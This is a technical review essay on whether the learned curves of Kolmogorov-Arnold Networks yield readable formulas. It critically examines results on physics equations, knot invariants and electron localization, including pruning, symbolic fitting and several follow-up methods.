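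The penalty on size doesn't fix the scale, though. Suppose we divide all the inner curves by ten and have the outer curves multiply their inputs by ten. The penalty on the inner edges then falls to a tenth, while the penalty on the outer edges and the entropy stay the same. Smaller hidden values always lower the penalty, so no particular scale minimizes it.

For positive inputs, sparsity is also a reason to prefer logarithms, which need three edges for a product, while the other two ways need six. Liu and colleagues obtained a solution of this kind by training a KAN on $x/y$ with positive inputs. It had one hidden node, two logarithmic curves and an exponential. When the inputs can be negative, logarithms are not available. The difference of squares, the version with $x^2+y^2$ and the whole family with $ax+by$ and $ax-by$ all have two hidden nodes and six edges, so edge counts do not distinguish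 them, and which one a reader sees depends on how training went.

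## Experiments on data with a known formula

If a network with readable curves can represent a known formula, tests on data from that formula can show whether training finds such curves. But many of these tests measure only prediction accuracy, and a network can predict almost perfectly with curves that look nothing like the parts of the formula.

### Reading a formula off a trained network

Liu and colleagues start with a network larger than the problem seems to need, and train it with their penalties on size and entropy. If $|\phi|_1$ is the size of an edge function (its average absolute output) and $|\Phi|_1$ is the total size of the edges in a layer, the layer's entropy is

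$$S=-\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{|\phi_{ij}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}.$$

Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the total size and entropy of all the layers. The user chooses $\lambda$, which is 0.01 or 0.001 in the tests on physics formulas. A layer's entropy is largest when all its edges have the same size. For the ten first-layer edges of a [2,5,1] KAN, that maximum is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If only two of those edges remain, one computing $\sin(\pi x)$ and the other $y^2$, the entropy is 0.64 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

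Pruning then removes whole nodes. Each hidden node has two scores, the size of its largest incoming edge and the size of its largest outgoing edge, and the software deletes the node unless both exceed 0.01. Rescaling a node's curves can lower its incoming score from 0.5 to 0.005, which causes the software to delete the node even though the rescaling doesn't change the network's output.

For each surviving curve, the user picks a named function $f$, such as a sine or a logarithm. The software fits $c\,f(ax+b)+d$ to the curve, trying a grid of values for $a$ and $b$ and finding $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. The fit needs these four numbers because the scaling in a trained network rarely matches the one a textbook would use. For example, a KAN might compute $0.5\sin(\pi x)+1$ on one edge and $0.5y^2$ on another, then apply $e^{2s-2}$ to their sum $s$, which gives $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$.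 Finally, the user retrains the network, adjusting only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ on each edge.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary user, Alice, who has data from $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ but doesn't know the formula. Alice trains a [2,5,1] KAN with the penalties, and four of the five hidden nodes turn out to be useless. Automatic pruning removes them and leaves a [2,1,1] network with three curves. Alice recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential, substitutes them and retrains. The error drops to machine precision, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, and the software prints

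$$1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}.$$

Alice supplies some of the knowledge in this story. She chooses the starting shape and $\lambda$, and she takes the decisive step "assuming that the user can correctly guess these symbolic formulas". A user who can't guess them can get suggestions from the software, but only of functions in a library that somebody has put together.

The retraining step is a good check because a wrong formula would usually leave a visible error, but it works this well only because the data contain no noise. With real measurements, the error would stop falling at about the noise level for both the right formula and a slightly wrong one. The curves are also easier to interpret in this example because it needs only one hidden node, so the function determines them up to shifts and rescalings.

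Finding the right shape also improves predictions. With 1,000 training points, the [2,5,1] network begins to overfit at about 50 grid intervals. The [2,1,1] network, which has fewer parameters, keeps improving on finer grids and reaches a lower test error.

Liu and colleagues accept that symbolic regression, which searches directly for a formula that fits the data, would be a reasonable choice here. They argue that a KAN still gives the user something to look at when the search for a formula fails. They trained a KAN on $\exp(J_0(20x)+y^2)$, where $J_0$ is a Bessel function, a wave that shrinks with distance from zero. The network learned the wave as a numerical curve, so a user could see its shape even if the library of known functions used to identify it didn't include Bessel functions.

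### Formulas from Feynman's textbooks

For a broader test, Liu and colleagues used 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, each with at least two variables after the units are removed. They compared MLPs with three kinds of KAN: networks whose shape they worked out by hand from the formula, larger networks without pruning, and pruned versions of those larger networks. The unpruned KANs and the MLPs had two to six layers, each of width five. They trained every combination of settings with three random seeds. For each equation and method, they reported the run with the lowest test error across all seeds and depths.

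Liu and colleagues found that KANs and MLPs performed comparably on average. In the best runs, the pruned KAN had the lower error on 15 of the 27 equations and the MLP on 12. They suggest that these formulas are too smooth and simple for KANs to gain much. Choosing runs by their test error makes every method's error look lower than it typically is, and a table of best runs doesn't show what to expect from a single run or whether another seed would have produced the same curves.

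The networks with hand-built shapes show that training can miss a solution that exists. For the brightness of light from a row of $n$ equal sources,

$$\frac{\sin^2(n\theta/2)}{\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

the best run of the hand-built network had an error of 0.385, while a pruned KAN of a different shape reached 0.001. Hand-built networks also had errors above 0.1 on two other equations. On both, the pruned KANs had errors below 0.005.

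The most accurate network doesn't necessarily have the simplest structure. The formula $n_0e^{-a}$ needs only three edges when $n_0$ is positive, because it equals $\exp(\ln n_0-a)$. The pruned KAN with the lowest error on this formula has six layers and twelve edges, in the shape [2,2,1,1,1,2,1]. Its error was about a seventh of the three-edge network's. Someone who selects networks by accuracy would therefore have to read twelve curves instead of three. The comparison covers only errors and network shapes, so it doesn't establish how many of the 27 formulas a reader could have recovered from the curves.

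### Adding velocities

For relativistic velocity addition, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, pruning produced a network with two layers instead of five. Liu and colleagues explain this using the identity $(u+v)/(1+uv)=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v)$, where $\operatorname{artanh}u$ and $\operatorname{artanh}v$ are the rapidities. For $u=v=0.5$, each rapidity is about 0.549, their sum is about 1.099, and $\tanh 1.099\approx0.8$, which matches the formula.

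The paper prints $\arctan$ where the identity needs $\operatorname{artanh}$, the inverse hyperbolic tangent. When both inputs are 0.5, the printed version gives $\tanh(0.464 + 0.464) \approx 0.729$ instead of the correct 0.8. The curves also differ in shape between −1 and 1, where $\arctan$ flattens towards the ends and $\operatorname{artanh}$ gets steeper without limit.

Liu and colleagues write that someone who had never heard of rapidity could potentially discover it from a KAN. Their results don't quite show this, because the pruned network has a second hidden node that the identity doesn't need, and the physicists who saw rapidity in the network already knew about it. The extra node may be there because the training velocities ranged from −1 to 1. $\operatorname{artanh}$ is already 2.65 at 0.99 and 3.80 at 0.999, and a spline on a limited grid can't fit it all the way to the ends.

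This is the example behind the paper's remark that compact networks can make interpretation "subtle". The five-layer network is longer, but each of its parts carries out an operation that appears in the formula (a product, a reciprocal, and another product). In the two-layer network, those operations are absorbed into the shapes of the curves. Pruning helps the reader up to a point by making a network smaller, but here the smaller network takes more knowledge of physics to understand.

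Even a perfectly learned rapidity curve would be hard to recognize as $\operatorname{artanh}x$. Between −0.5 and 0.5, $\tan x$ differs from it by at most 0.003, and substituting $\tan$ changes the answer for $u=v=0.5$ only from 0.8 to 0.798. Somebody with data from slow particles only could easily choose the wrong function.

### Why fitting each curve alone is fragile

Such near-ties are common because a named function can be stretched and shifted. For example, the stretched cosine $200\,(1-\cos(0.1y))$ differs from $y^2$ by less than 0.001 everywhere between −1 and 1. A smaller number inside the cosine, with the factor in front rescaled to match, brings it closer still. The small errors in a learned spline can therefore determine whether the cosine or the parabola fits it better. The choice matters outside the range of the data, since at $y=30$ the parabola gives 900 and the cosine 398.

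Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, describe two weaknesses of choosing a formula for each curve separately. One is this ambiguity, combined with the difficulty of fitting the formula. A program adjusting the frequency and shift of a sine can get stuck at a poor solution, and its result depends on its starting values. A new seed or a different grid can therefore change which named function is chosen for the same edge.

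The other weakness is that fitting one curve at a time doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the result. Suppose the formula for the parabola in $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ is too high by 0.05. This raises the output by 0.05 at $x=y=0$, but by 0.38 at $x=0.5$ and $y=1$, where the exponential is much steeper. A separate fit counts both errors equally. In a deeper network, later curves also receive inputs that did not occur in training.

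### Testing each formula inside the network

To avoid these problems, Sovrano and colleagues test each candidate function in the whole network. Their program takes the most important edge that is still a numerical curve and replaces it with a named function. It retrains the entire network for 100 steps, records the error on validation data and restores the old state. After trying every function in the library, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next edge.

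The test used ten of the Feynman formulas, this time with units, and up to 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points for each. The library had 25 functions, including $\tan$ and $\operatorname{artanh}$. Each network had one hidden layer, with several ordinary nodes and two that multiply. The test compared five pipelines. Two fitted each curve separately and two used the in-context method. In each pair, one network had splines and the other had radial functions, which are sums of bell-shaped bumps. The fifth, a faster variant, gave every edge an adjustable mixture of all 25 functions from the start, thinned out the mixture during training and ran a short in-context search among the functions that remained.

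The experiments started from one reference setting and changed one of three things at a time: the number of ordinary hidden nodes (from 5 to 100), the penalty strength (from 0.0001 to 0.1) or the number of pruning rounds (from one to five). They also included runs of the reference setting with three seeds. The table gives the median squared test error over the changes in settings. Errors for different formulas are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

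| Quantity | Separate fitting, splines | In-context, splines | Best of the five pipelines | Reduction by the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, $\mu N$ | 9.49 | 0.0331 | 0.0212 (in-context, radial) | 99.8% |
| Gravity between two masses | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | 0.000248 (in-context, splines) | 99.8% |
| Kinetic energy in three dimensions | 69.4 | 0.643 | 0.643 (in-context, splines) | 99.1% |
| Relativistic mass | 0.0736 | 0.00238 | 0.00134 (in-context, radial) | 98.2% |
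| Potential of a moving charge | 0.00113 | 0.0000325 | 0.0000325 (in-context, splines) | 97.1% |
| Doppler shift | 0.0188 | 0.00272 | 0.00209 (in-context, radial) | 88.9% |
| Magnetic moment | 0.000217 | 0.000672 | 0.0000305 (separate, radial) | 85.9% |
| Dipole field, from angle and distance | 0.000222 | 0.000216 | 0.0000670 (separate, radial) | 69.8% |
| Field of a point charge | 0.000381 | 0.000141 | 0.000141 (in-context, splines) | 63.0% |
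| Dipole field, from coordinates | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | 0.00223 (separate, radial) | 13.6% |

The abstract's "up to 99.8%" is the top of a range that goes down to 13.6%, with a median of 93%. This range favors the in-context method because it uses the best pipeline for each formula, chosen after the results were known. For three formulas, the best pipeline fits every curve separately and improves only by replacing splines with radial functions. If we keep the splines and change only how we choose formulas, the in-context method removes more than 99% of the error for three formulas, makes little difference for the two dipole fields, and triples the error for the magnetic moment.

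Separate fitting fails badly on some easy problems. Friction is the product of two inputs, and the network has nodes that multiply, yet separate fitting had a median squared error of 9.49. For kinetic energy at the reference setting, its squared error averaged 1,310 over the three seeds (standard deviation 2,210), compared with 0.74 (standard deviation 0.39) for the in-context method. The in-context method's gain in stability on formulas like these is large and convincing.

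But part of the improvement may come from extra training. Trying 25 functions for 100 steps each takes 2,500 steps for a single edge, while each ordinary stage of training takes 200, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the computing budgets. They also switched off the preference for simpler functions that separate fitting can use to break near-ties, in order to isolate the effect of testing formulas in context. Some users of the standard software would have that preference on. The faster variant produced no successful run at the reference setting for gravity or kinetic energy. Sovrano and colleagues think it discarded useful functions before the mixtures had settled.

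It is much less clear whether the pipelines recovered the right formulas. Sovrano and colleagues inspected the results and describe the in-context formulas as qualitatively more consistent. They don't count the correct formulas or measure how closely the formulas from two runs agree, and they leave such measures to future work. The measures would need some care because one formula can be written in many algebraically equivalent forms. In-context selection also favors functions with low error, but a wrong function on one edge can have low error while most other edges are still flexible curves that can adapt to compensate.

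### Learning the right depth

Pruning nodes does not remove layers, so a network with too many layers may spread one step of a formula over several of them. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) shows this with $\sin(x+y^2)$ and a KAN of shape [2,2,1,1], which has one layer and one node more than it needs. An ordinary KAN fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled any part of the formula.

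Bagrow and Bongard then gave each edge a gate that training could close, and penalized every gate left open. The fit improved, and the first layer now contained curves like $x$ and $y^2$, but the sine was still spread over the two remaining layers. The network reached a suitable depth only when it could also skip layers. They tried two ways of allowing this. Forward connections pass the inputs and early results directly to later layers, and exits let the network produce its output after any layer.

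One experiment tested all eight combinations of edge gates, forward connections and exits on ten formulas from the Nguyen benchmark, a standard collection for symbolic regression, with ten seeds for each. Edge gates alone made the networks smaller but less accurate than ordinary KANs on all ten formulas. Adding forward connections or exits generally made the networks smaller and more accurate.

Networks for harder problems can also be made much smaller. For the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics with known equations, gates and exits together reduced the network from 48 edges to 16 with no loss of accuracy. For the compressive strength of concrete, which has no known formula, all three mechanisms together reduced the network from 351 edges to 64, with a typical error of 4.87 megapascals compared with 4.91 for the larger network. In a model of three interacting species, edge gates reduced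 accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Bagrow and Bongard attribute this to excessive penalties and suggest that a network must start with enough spare capacity for pruning to work.

These results are good evidence for learning the depth together with the curves. They are weaker evidence about readability, because the experiments count edges and layers, and only the small sine example compares the learned curves with the true ones.

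### Named functions during training

Bagrow and Bongard also tried putting named functions into the network from the start, in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026). In their network, S2KAN, each edge function is a sum of candidates: simple functions such as $x^2$ or a sine, families of waves or polynomials, and a spline. Every candidate has a gate. The penalty counts roughly how many parameters remain in use, so a named function counts as 1 and a spline as 15. Training can lower the penalty by closing the spline's gate if the named functions are sufficient, and the spline remains available if they aren't.

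To measure the effect, they define symbolic fidelity, the share of active edges whose curve a short formula can match. A sum of at most one, two or three named functions must account for at least 99.99% of the curve's variance at the strict setting and at least 99% at the looser one.

Bagrow and Bongard's opening example is $\sin(x)/x$, computed by a network that multiplies two learned curves. The ordinary KAN was accurate, but neither of its curves matched a single named function, so its fidelity was 0%, compared with 100% for S2KAN. Both curves take the same input, so multiplying one by any function that is never zero and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged. The ordinary KAN can therefore fit the data without finding the sine and the reciprocal. S2KAN had both functions in its dictionary. When they removed the reciprocal, S2KAN's spline learned it almost exactly in three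 of five runs, whereas the ordinary KAN's splines never did.

On the Nguyen formulas, S2KAN had the higher median fidelity in 114 of 180 comparisons and tied in the rest. Some of this advantage comes from the fidelity measure, which is based on several of the functions that S2KAN could choose during training. S2KAN's predictions were less accurate. Bagrow and Bongard tested each of the ten formulas with three network shapes, and a network passed if its median error was at most 1% of the target's spread. Ordinary KANs passed in 29 of the 30 cases and S2KAN in 23. Both failed on $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$ with the smallest network, which can only add a function of $x$ to a function of $y$. S2KAN's other six failures were on three formulas, each with the two larger shapes.

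The worst of these failures shows that a network can have high fidelity but low accuracy. For $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$ with the largest network, S2KAN explained a median of only 80% of the variation in the test data, and a quarter of the runs explained less than 28%. Yet its median fidelity at the strict setting, with up to two named functions for each edge, was 100%. The ordinary KAN was almost perfectly accurate but had a fidelity of 12.5%. In the smallest network for $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$, S2KAN closed every gate, which left no active edges to test, so its fidelity was 100% by convention.

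A similar problem arose with the species model. With the full penalty, S2KAN cut the parameter count from 405 to a median of 87.5 and raised the fidelity. Its error in predicting the next step was about five times the ordinary KAN's, though still small. The real system is chaotic, so tiny differences in its state grow over time. In the median S2KAN model they did not grow, so a compact network of recognisable curves had failed to reproduce the chaos, the system's most important feature.

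The method looks better on data about concrete, although without a formula the test has to rely on engineering knowledge. Concrete of a fixed composition should generally get stronger as it cures. Ordinary KANs predicted a noticeable loss of strength at some age for 63.5% of the recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN, even though S2KAN's overall error was slightly higher. In one S2KAN model, the branch that contributed most to the increase in strength applied a combination of a straight line and two waves to the logarithm of age. Bagrow and Bongard caution against reading a periodic effect into this, since concrete doesn't strengthen in waves and the combination merely has the right curvature over the ages in the data. They also stress that fidelity applies to single edges, so a network can score 100% and still produce an unwieldy formula.

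*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no splines in the network. Each unit forms weighted sums of its inputs, and training gradually reduces it to one sum and one named function. The design is therefore closer to an MLP in which training selects each node's activation function than to a KAN with a curve on every connection. The network computes with the selected functions themselves, so there is no separate fitting step that could introduce errors.

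The simplest test was a success. Trained on $x^2$ between 0 and 5, the network kept one unit with a straight line and one with a square, discarded the others, and continued to follow the parabola outside the training range. The next target was

$$\frac{\sin(3x)}{1+x^2}+0.4\cos(5x).$$

The relative error was 0.8%, and the six chosen functions included a sine, a cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$. These are the right kinds of function, but the network combines them incorrectly. The formula multiplies a sine by $1/(1+x^2)$, while the network's last layer applies the cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$ to mixtures of sines of earlier results.

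In the physics tests, the networks had four layers and kept nearly all their units. One problem has the solution $\sin^3(6x)$, which the available functions can express exactly with two units:

$$\sin^3(6x)=\tfrac34\sin(6x)-\tfrac14\sin(18x).$$

Training produced a much longer expression. On the interval from −2 to 2, the first layer contained a cosine, two exponentials and three squares. On the interval from −4 to 4, it contained three sines, a cosine and two straight lines. Faroughi and colleagues see the larger number of sines on the longer interval as a sign that the network is uncovering the correct form. The network does predict well on that interval, with a relative error of 0.9%, compared with more than 20% for the two networks without symbolic choices. But the same short formula led to very different networks on the two intervals, which suggests that the choice of functions depends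 heavily on the training data.

Another test used a modified Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a system that settles into a steady rhythm. Faroughi and colleagues supplied the form of the equations and trained the network to learn the motion and three unknown coefficients. With data up to time 20, the estimates were 1.0000, 0.0099 and 0.9998, where the true values are 1, 0.01 and 1. With data up to time 50, the estimate of the smallest coefficient was 7% too low. The network estimated the coefficients well, but it did not discover the governing law, and its layers of sines and cosines describe only the motion.

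The last test was Laplace's equation on a square, with the solution $\sin(\pi x)\sinh(\pi y)$. The network's error was 0.1%, less than half that of a comparable MLP, and it used many sines and hyperbolic functions. Faroughi and colleagues take this as evidence that it identified the structure of the solution. However, five of the eight available functions were sines, hyperbolic functions or close relatives, including the exponential. The network could have represented the product exactly by computing $\sin(\pi x)$ and $\sinh(\pi y)$ in one layer and taking a difference of squares in the next. But it used no squares after the first layer, and its last layer applied hyperbolic functions and a sine to mixtures of everything before them. Someone who didn't already know the solution would have had to read more than twenty named functions, with no obvious way to reduce them to a product of two.

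## Case studies in mathematics and physics

Researchers usually have no known formula to compare a KAN's curves with. Liu and colleagues tried KANs on parts of two research problems, one about knots and one about electrons in irregular materials. Experts had already solved these parts, so we can check the conclusions drawn from the curves.

### The signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent or stretched. The signature $\sigma$, an even whole number, comes from algebra. Other invariants come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic (negatively curved) shape. Two geometric invariants describe the surface of a tube around the knot, unrolled onto a flat plane. Going once along the tube moves a point by a length $\lambda$,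 the longitudinal translation, and going once around it moves the point by a complex number $\mu$, the meridional translation. The real part of $\mu$, written $\mu_r$, is measured in the direction of $\lambda$, and the imaginary part, $\mu_i$, at right angles to it.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to its signature. They trained an MLP to predict the signature from geometric invariants, and it was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. They then measured how strongly the prediction error responded to a small change in each input, a method called gradient saliency. It picked out $\mu_r$, $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$. The mathematicians on the team combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope,

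$$\text{slope}=\operatorname{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)=\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2},$$

and found that the signature is roughly half of it. Their first conjecture about the size of the discrepancy was false, and they constructed the counterexamples themselves. They then proved that $|2\sigma-\text{slope}|$ is at most a constant times the knot's hyperbolic volume divided by the cube of another invariant, the injectivity radius.

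Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to predict a knot's signature from 17 invariants, choosing among 14 possible values. Their [17,1,14] network has a single hidden node and 31 edges. It reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, compared with 78.0% for the earlier MLP, which they say had 300,000 parameters.

Liu and colleagues themselves report that the Shi Lab at Georgia Tech soon found an MLP with only 60 parameters that reaches 80% accuracy. The lab's public code, SHI-Labs' *CompactNet* (2024), lists an MLP with two hidden neurons and 78 parameters at 80.85%, and one with three hidden neurons and 110 parameters at 82.42%. A rerun of the original large MLP, which actually has 190,214 parameters, gave 81.38%. The KAN therefore has no advantage in size and almost none in accuracy. A person could also read the 34 input weights of an MLP with two hidden neurons.

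### The real part or the imaginary part

The KAN software draws an edge more darkly the larger its output, so a user can see at a glance which inputs the network relies on. In the knot network $\mu_r$ stood out, $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ had a slight effect, and the rest had little. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the earlier study, which in their account found $\mu_i$ most important. (The main text of Davies and colleagues names all three quantities without ranking them, and their example plot shows the signature against $\mu_r$.)

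Liu and colleagues ran ablations, which test how well a network does with only some of its inputs. Accuracy was 65.0% with $\mu_r$ alone and 43.8% with $\mu_i$ alone, so $\mu_r$ is more informative about the signature by itself. This is because the denominator and $\lambda$ in the formula for the slope are both positive, so the slope has the same sign as $\mu_r$, whereas $\mu_i$ gives no information about whether the signature is positive or negative.

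The ablations don't show that the saliency method was wrong, because saliency measures gradients rather than how much information an input carries. Where $\mu_r=\mu_i$, a tiny change in $\mu_r$ barely affects the slope, while the same change in $\mu_i$ has a larger effect. The most informative input can therefore have a small gradient at many data points. The two networks may also have computed similar predictions in different ways, since networks with different components can fit the same data well.

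The KAN's curves are only an approximate guide to the relation. All 14 outputs depend on one hidden sum, with one curve for each input, and no function of such a sum can reproduce the natural slope exactly. If one could, the slope's partial derivative with respect to $\mu_r$ divided by its partial derivative with respect to $\mu_i$ would be a function of $\mu_r$ times a function of $\mu_i$. The ratio is actually $(\mu_r^2-\mu_i^2)/(2\mu_r\mu_i)$, which is not such a product.

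### Formulas for the signature

Liu and colleagues next used symbolic substitution to look for a formula based on the three important inputs. The last column of the table gives the squared correlation between each formula and the natural slope.

| Formula | Test accuracy | $r^2$ with the natural slope |
|---|---|---|
| Natural slope, found by people | 83.1% | 1 |
| [3,1] KAN, automatic | 62.6% | 0.897 |
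| [3,1,1] KAN, automatic | 71.9% | 0.934 |
| [3,2,1] KAN, automatic | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| [3,2,1] KAN, fitted to a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% | 0.997 |
| One KAN divided by another | 77.8% | 0.977 |

The most accurate automatic formula nests exponentials inside exponentials and includes a sine, a tangent, an arctangent and more than twenty constants. Its values match the natural slope almost perfectly, but nobody could guess the natural slope from the formula.

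The formula that does resemble the human one, with top and bottom divided by 4.76, is

$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2+0.74\,\mu_i^2+0.65\,\mu_i}.$$

The numerator is right, and the denominator has the two squares plus an extra term in $\mu_i$. When $\mu_i$ is about 1.23, the extra term exactly makes up for the smaller coefficient of $\mu_i^2$, and the whole expression equals 0.79 times the natural slope. But to get this formula, Liu and colleagues had to assume that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials. That assumption determines much of the result, and one could fit the same kind of ratio to the output of any network.

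They also trained one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator, so people, not the network, again supplied the division. The resulting formula uses only $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, although $\mu_i$ was available. Multiplied out, its numerator is $0.02+0.58\mu_r-0.03\mu_r^2$, which is nearly proportional to $\mu_r$ when $\mu_r$ is small. This result is more readable, but about five points less accurate than the natural slope.

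Ratios seem to be difficult in general. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) compares methods on a physical resonance whose true formula has a polynomial in the denominator. Both a KAN and PySR, a program that searches directly for formulas, approximated the peak with other functions, such as exponentials. A network made of ratios of polynomials found the right structure, but it had the correct form built in from the start.

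### Relations without a chosen target

In the earlier work, people decided that the signature was the quantity to predict. Liu and colleagues also tried a search that treats all 18 invariants alike. They made fake knots by shuffling each invariant separately across the dataset, which breaks any relation between the invariants but preserves the range of values of each. A [18,1,1] KAN then learned to tell real knots from fake ones. They fixed its last curve as a narrow bell centred on zero, so the network recognises a knot as real when

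$$g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_{18}(x_{18})\approx0.$$

The learned curves $g_i$ therefore describe a relation among the invariants, and a flat curve means that its invariant plays no part.

The researchers trained 200 networks, using 100 random seeds at each of two penalty strengths, and the results fell into three groups. One contained the signature, $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, whose relation was already known from the earlier study. Another contained the injectivity radius and the length of a short closed path in the space around the knot. The curves for these two quantities were mirror images of each other, which suggested that the quantities were proportional. A scatter plot then revealed an inequality between them that geometers already knew.

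The third group had three logarithmic curves, for $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and the volume $V$ inside the tube. Liu and colleagues read this as $V=\mu_r\lambda$ and call it true by definition. The formula can't be right as printed, because a volume is positive and $\mu_r$ can be negative. The imaginary part $\mu_i$ does fit, because the tube's surface unrolls into a parallelogram of area $\lambda\mu_i$, and $V$ is half of that. This may only be a labeling error, but it confuses the two inputs that the ablations were meant to distinguish.

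The 200 runs are better evidence than a single network because they show which relations recur from different random starts, though each run reveals only one of the three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that "we have not discovered anything new yet". They suggest that deeper networks might find more, since a single hidden sum can express only relations that can be written as a sum of one-variable functions, one for each invariant.

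### Where electrons get trapped

Irregularities in a material can trap electrons in one region, so that the material stops conducting, an effect called Anderson localization. In some systems, electron states at certain energies are localized, while those at other energies extend through the whole system. Physicists call the boundary between these energies the mobility edge.

Liu and colleagues studied three models in which an electron hops along a chain of sites whose energies follow a wave pattern that never exactly repeats. Theorists had already derived the exact boundary between localized and extended states for all three models. Liu and colleagues computed many electron states numerically, measured how far each one spreads, and trained KANs to separate the localized states from the extended ones. The network's boundary is where its output, before conversion to a probability, equals zero.

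In the mosaic model, the wave affects only sites at regular intervals, and the boundary gives the wave's strength $\lambda$ as a function of the energy $E$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one used for knots.) The imaginary user, Alice, assumes that the boundary has the form $\lambda-h(E)=0$ and fixes the curve for $\lambda$ as a straight line. The KAN then only has to learn $h$, and the learned curve matches the theory well. This result is the easiest of the three to read because Alice's assumption reduces the problem to plotting one function of one variable.

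The generalized Aubry-André model has another parameter, $\alpha$, which changes the shape of the wave. The exact boundary is $\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0$. Alice sees that a [4,2,1,1] KAN ignores the phase of the wave, which is correct, and that nearly all its other curves look like straight lines or parabolas. After she limits the software to these, she gets a formula that, divided through by 21.06, is

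$$\alpha E+2.14\lambda-2.59+0.07E^2+0.03E+0.17\alpha^2+0.04\alpha=0,$$

which classifies about 99% of the states correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that she could cross out the small terms and round the coefficients, which would take her close to the true answer. It would certainly give her the right terms. Dropping the small ones leaves $\alpha E+2.14\lambda-2.59=0$. But rounding to whole numbers now gives a constant of 3 instead of 2, and for $\alpha=0$ this moves the boundary from $\lambda=1$ to $\lambda=1.5$. The small terms were compensating for the wrong constant, so she would have to refit the formula after removing them.

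The modified Aubry-André model lets electrons hop over longer distances, and a parameter $p$ sets how quickly these hops become weaker. The exact boundary is

$$E+e^p-\lambda\cosh p=0,$$

where $\cosh$ is the hyperbolic cosine, $\cosh p=\tfrac12(e^p+e^{-p})$. A [4,2,1,1] KAN reached only about 75% accuracy, so Alice moves to a [4,3,1,1] network, which reaches 98.4%. Automatic substitution turns it into a long formula of sines, arctangents, a hyperbolic tangent and an exponential, with 97.1% accuracy.

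Alice then takes over and prunes the network to [4,2,1,1], which is now 97.7% accurate. She replaces every curve that doesn't depend on $p$ with a line or a parabola. For $p$, she can guess that the boundary involves $\cosh p$, which gives an accuracy of just under 97%, or use parabolas, which give a simpler formula but lower the accuracy to 95.4%.

Even the correct guess doesn't produce the law. The formula contains $\cosh(0.11p+0.4)$ inside a square multiplied by 2572.45. Expanding it at $p=0$ gives main terms in $\lambda$ of about $246\lambda$ and $-264\lambda$, which nearly cancel. Liu and colleagues describe Alice's choices as turning a "knob" that trades accuracy for simplicity. The exact law is both much simpler and more accurate (98.6%) than any of these formulas, so the trade-off comes from this way of searching, not from the physics. They again prefer KANs to symbolic regression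 because "KANs will always return something useful". A user who didn't know the answer would have trouble telling a useful formula from one that merely classifies well.

### Many interacting particles

The models above describe one electron at a time. Dai, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension*, studied eight interacting particles on a ring of 16 sites with random energies. When the disorder is weak, the system settles into thermal equilibrium and its states are called ergodic. Strong disorder localizes the states, and the system retains information about its initial state. No exact formula for the boundary between ergodic and localized states is available for comparison.

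Dai and colleagues described each state by four quantities that physicists already use to study this transition. Two of them, the inverse participation ratio and the Shannon entropy, measure how widely the state is spread over the possible arrangements of particles. The other two measure how strongly neighbouring states mix and how their energies are spaced. Dai and colleagues labelled 20,000 states, half at disorder strength 0.2 and half at 12. They trained a [4,5,1] KAN on 10,000 of them, and it classified more than 99.9% of the rest correctly. When they applied it to disorder strengths in between, its predictions gave a curved boundary across the energies, with the crossover at a disorder strength of about 2.8.

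The KAN's boundary agrees closely with one from a convolutional network that received all 12,870 probabilities describing each state. It also agrees with a map based directly on the inverse participation ratio, but this is a weaker check because the ratio is one of the KAN's inputs. Earlier work that extrapolated from systems of different sizes put the transition near 3.7. The KAN's high accuracy doesn't show where the transition lies, because states at strengths 0.2 and 12 are so different that many boundaries would separate them equally well. When Dai and colleagues trained a separate KAN on each of the four quantities, the networks placed the transition differently, which they take as a reason to combine the quantities.

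The paper gets very little from the shapes of the curves; it plots one edge function to explain how splines work and doesn't derive a formula. Its interpretation relies on importance scores for the edges. The participation ratio and the entropy have the most edges with scores above a threshold. The paper defines the score as the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to an edge's output. Taken literally, this definition would give the same score to all four edges entering a hidden node, because the node adds their outputs. The published scores for one node range from 0.00005 to 0.19, so the software must have computed something else. The ranking is plausible, but physicists can learn from it only which of their measurements the network used, not how those measurements combine.

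### Zero or not zero

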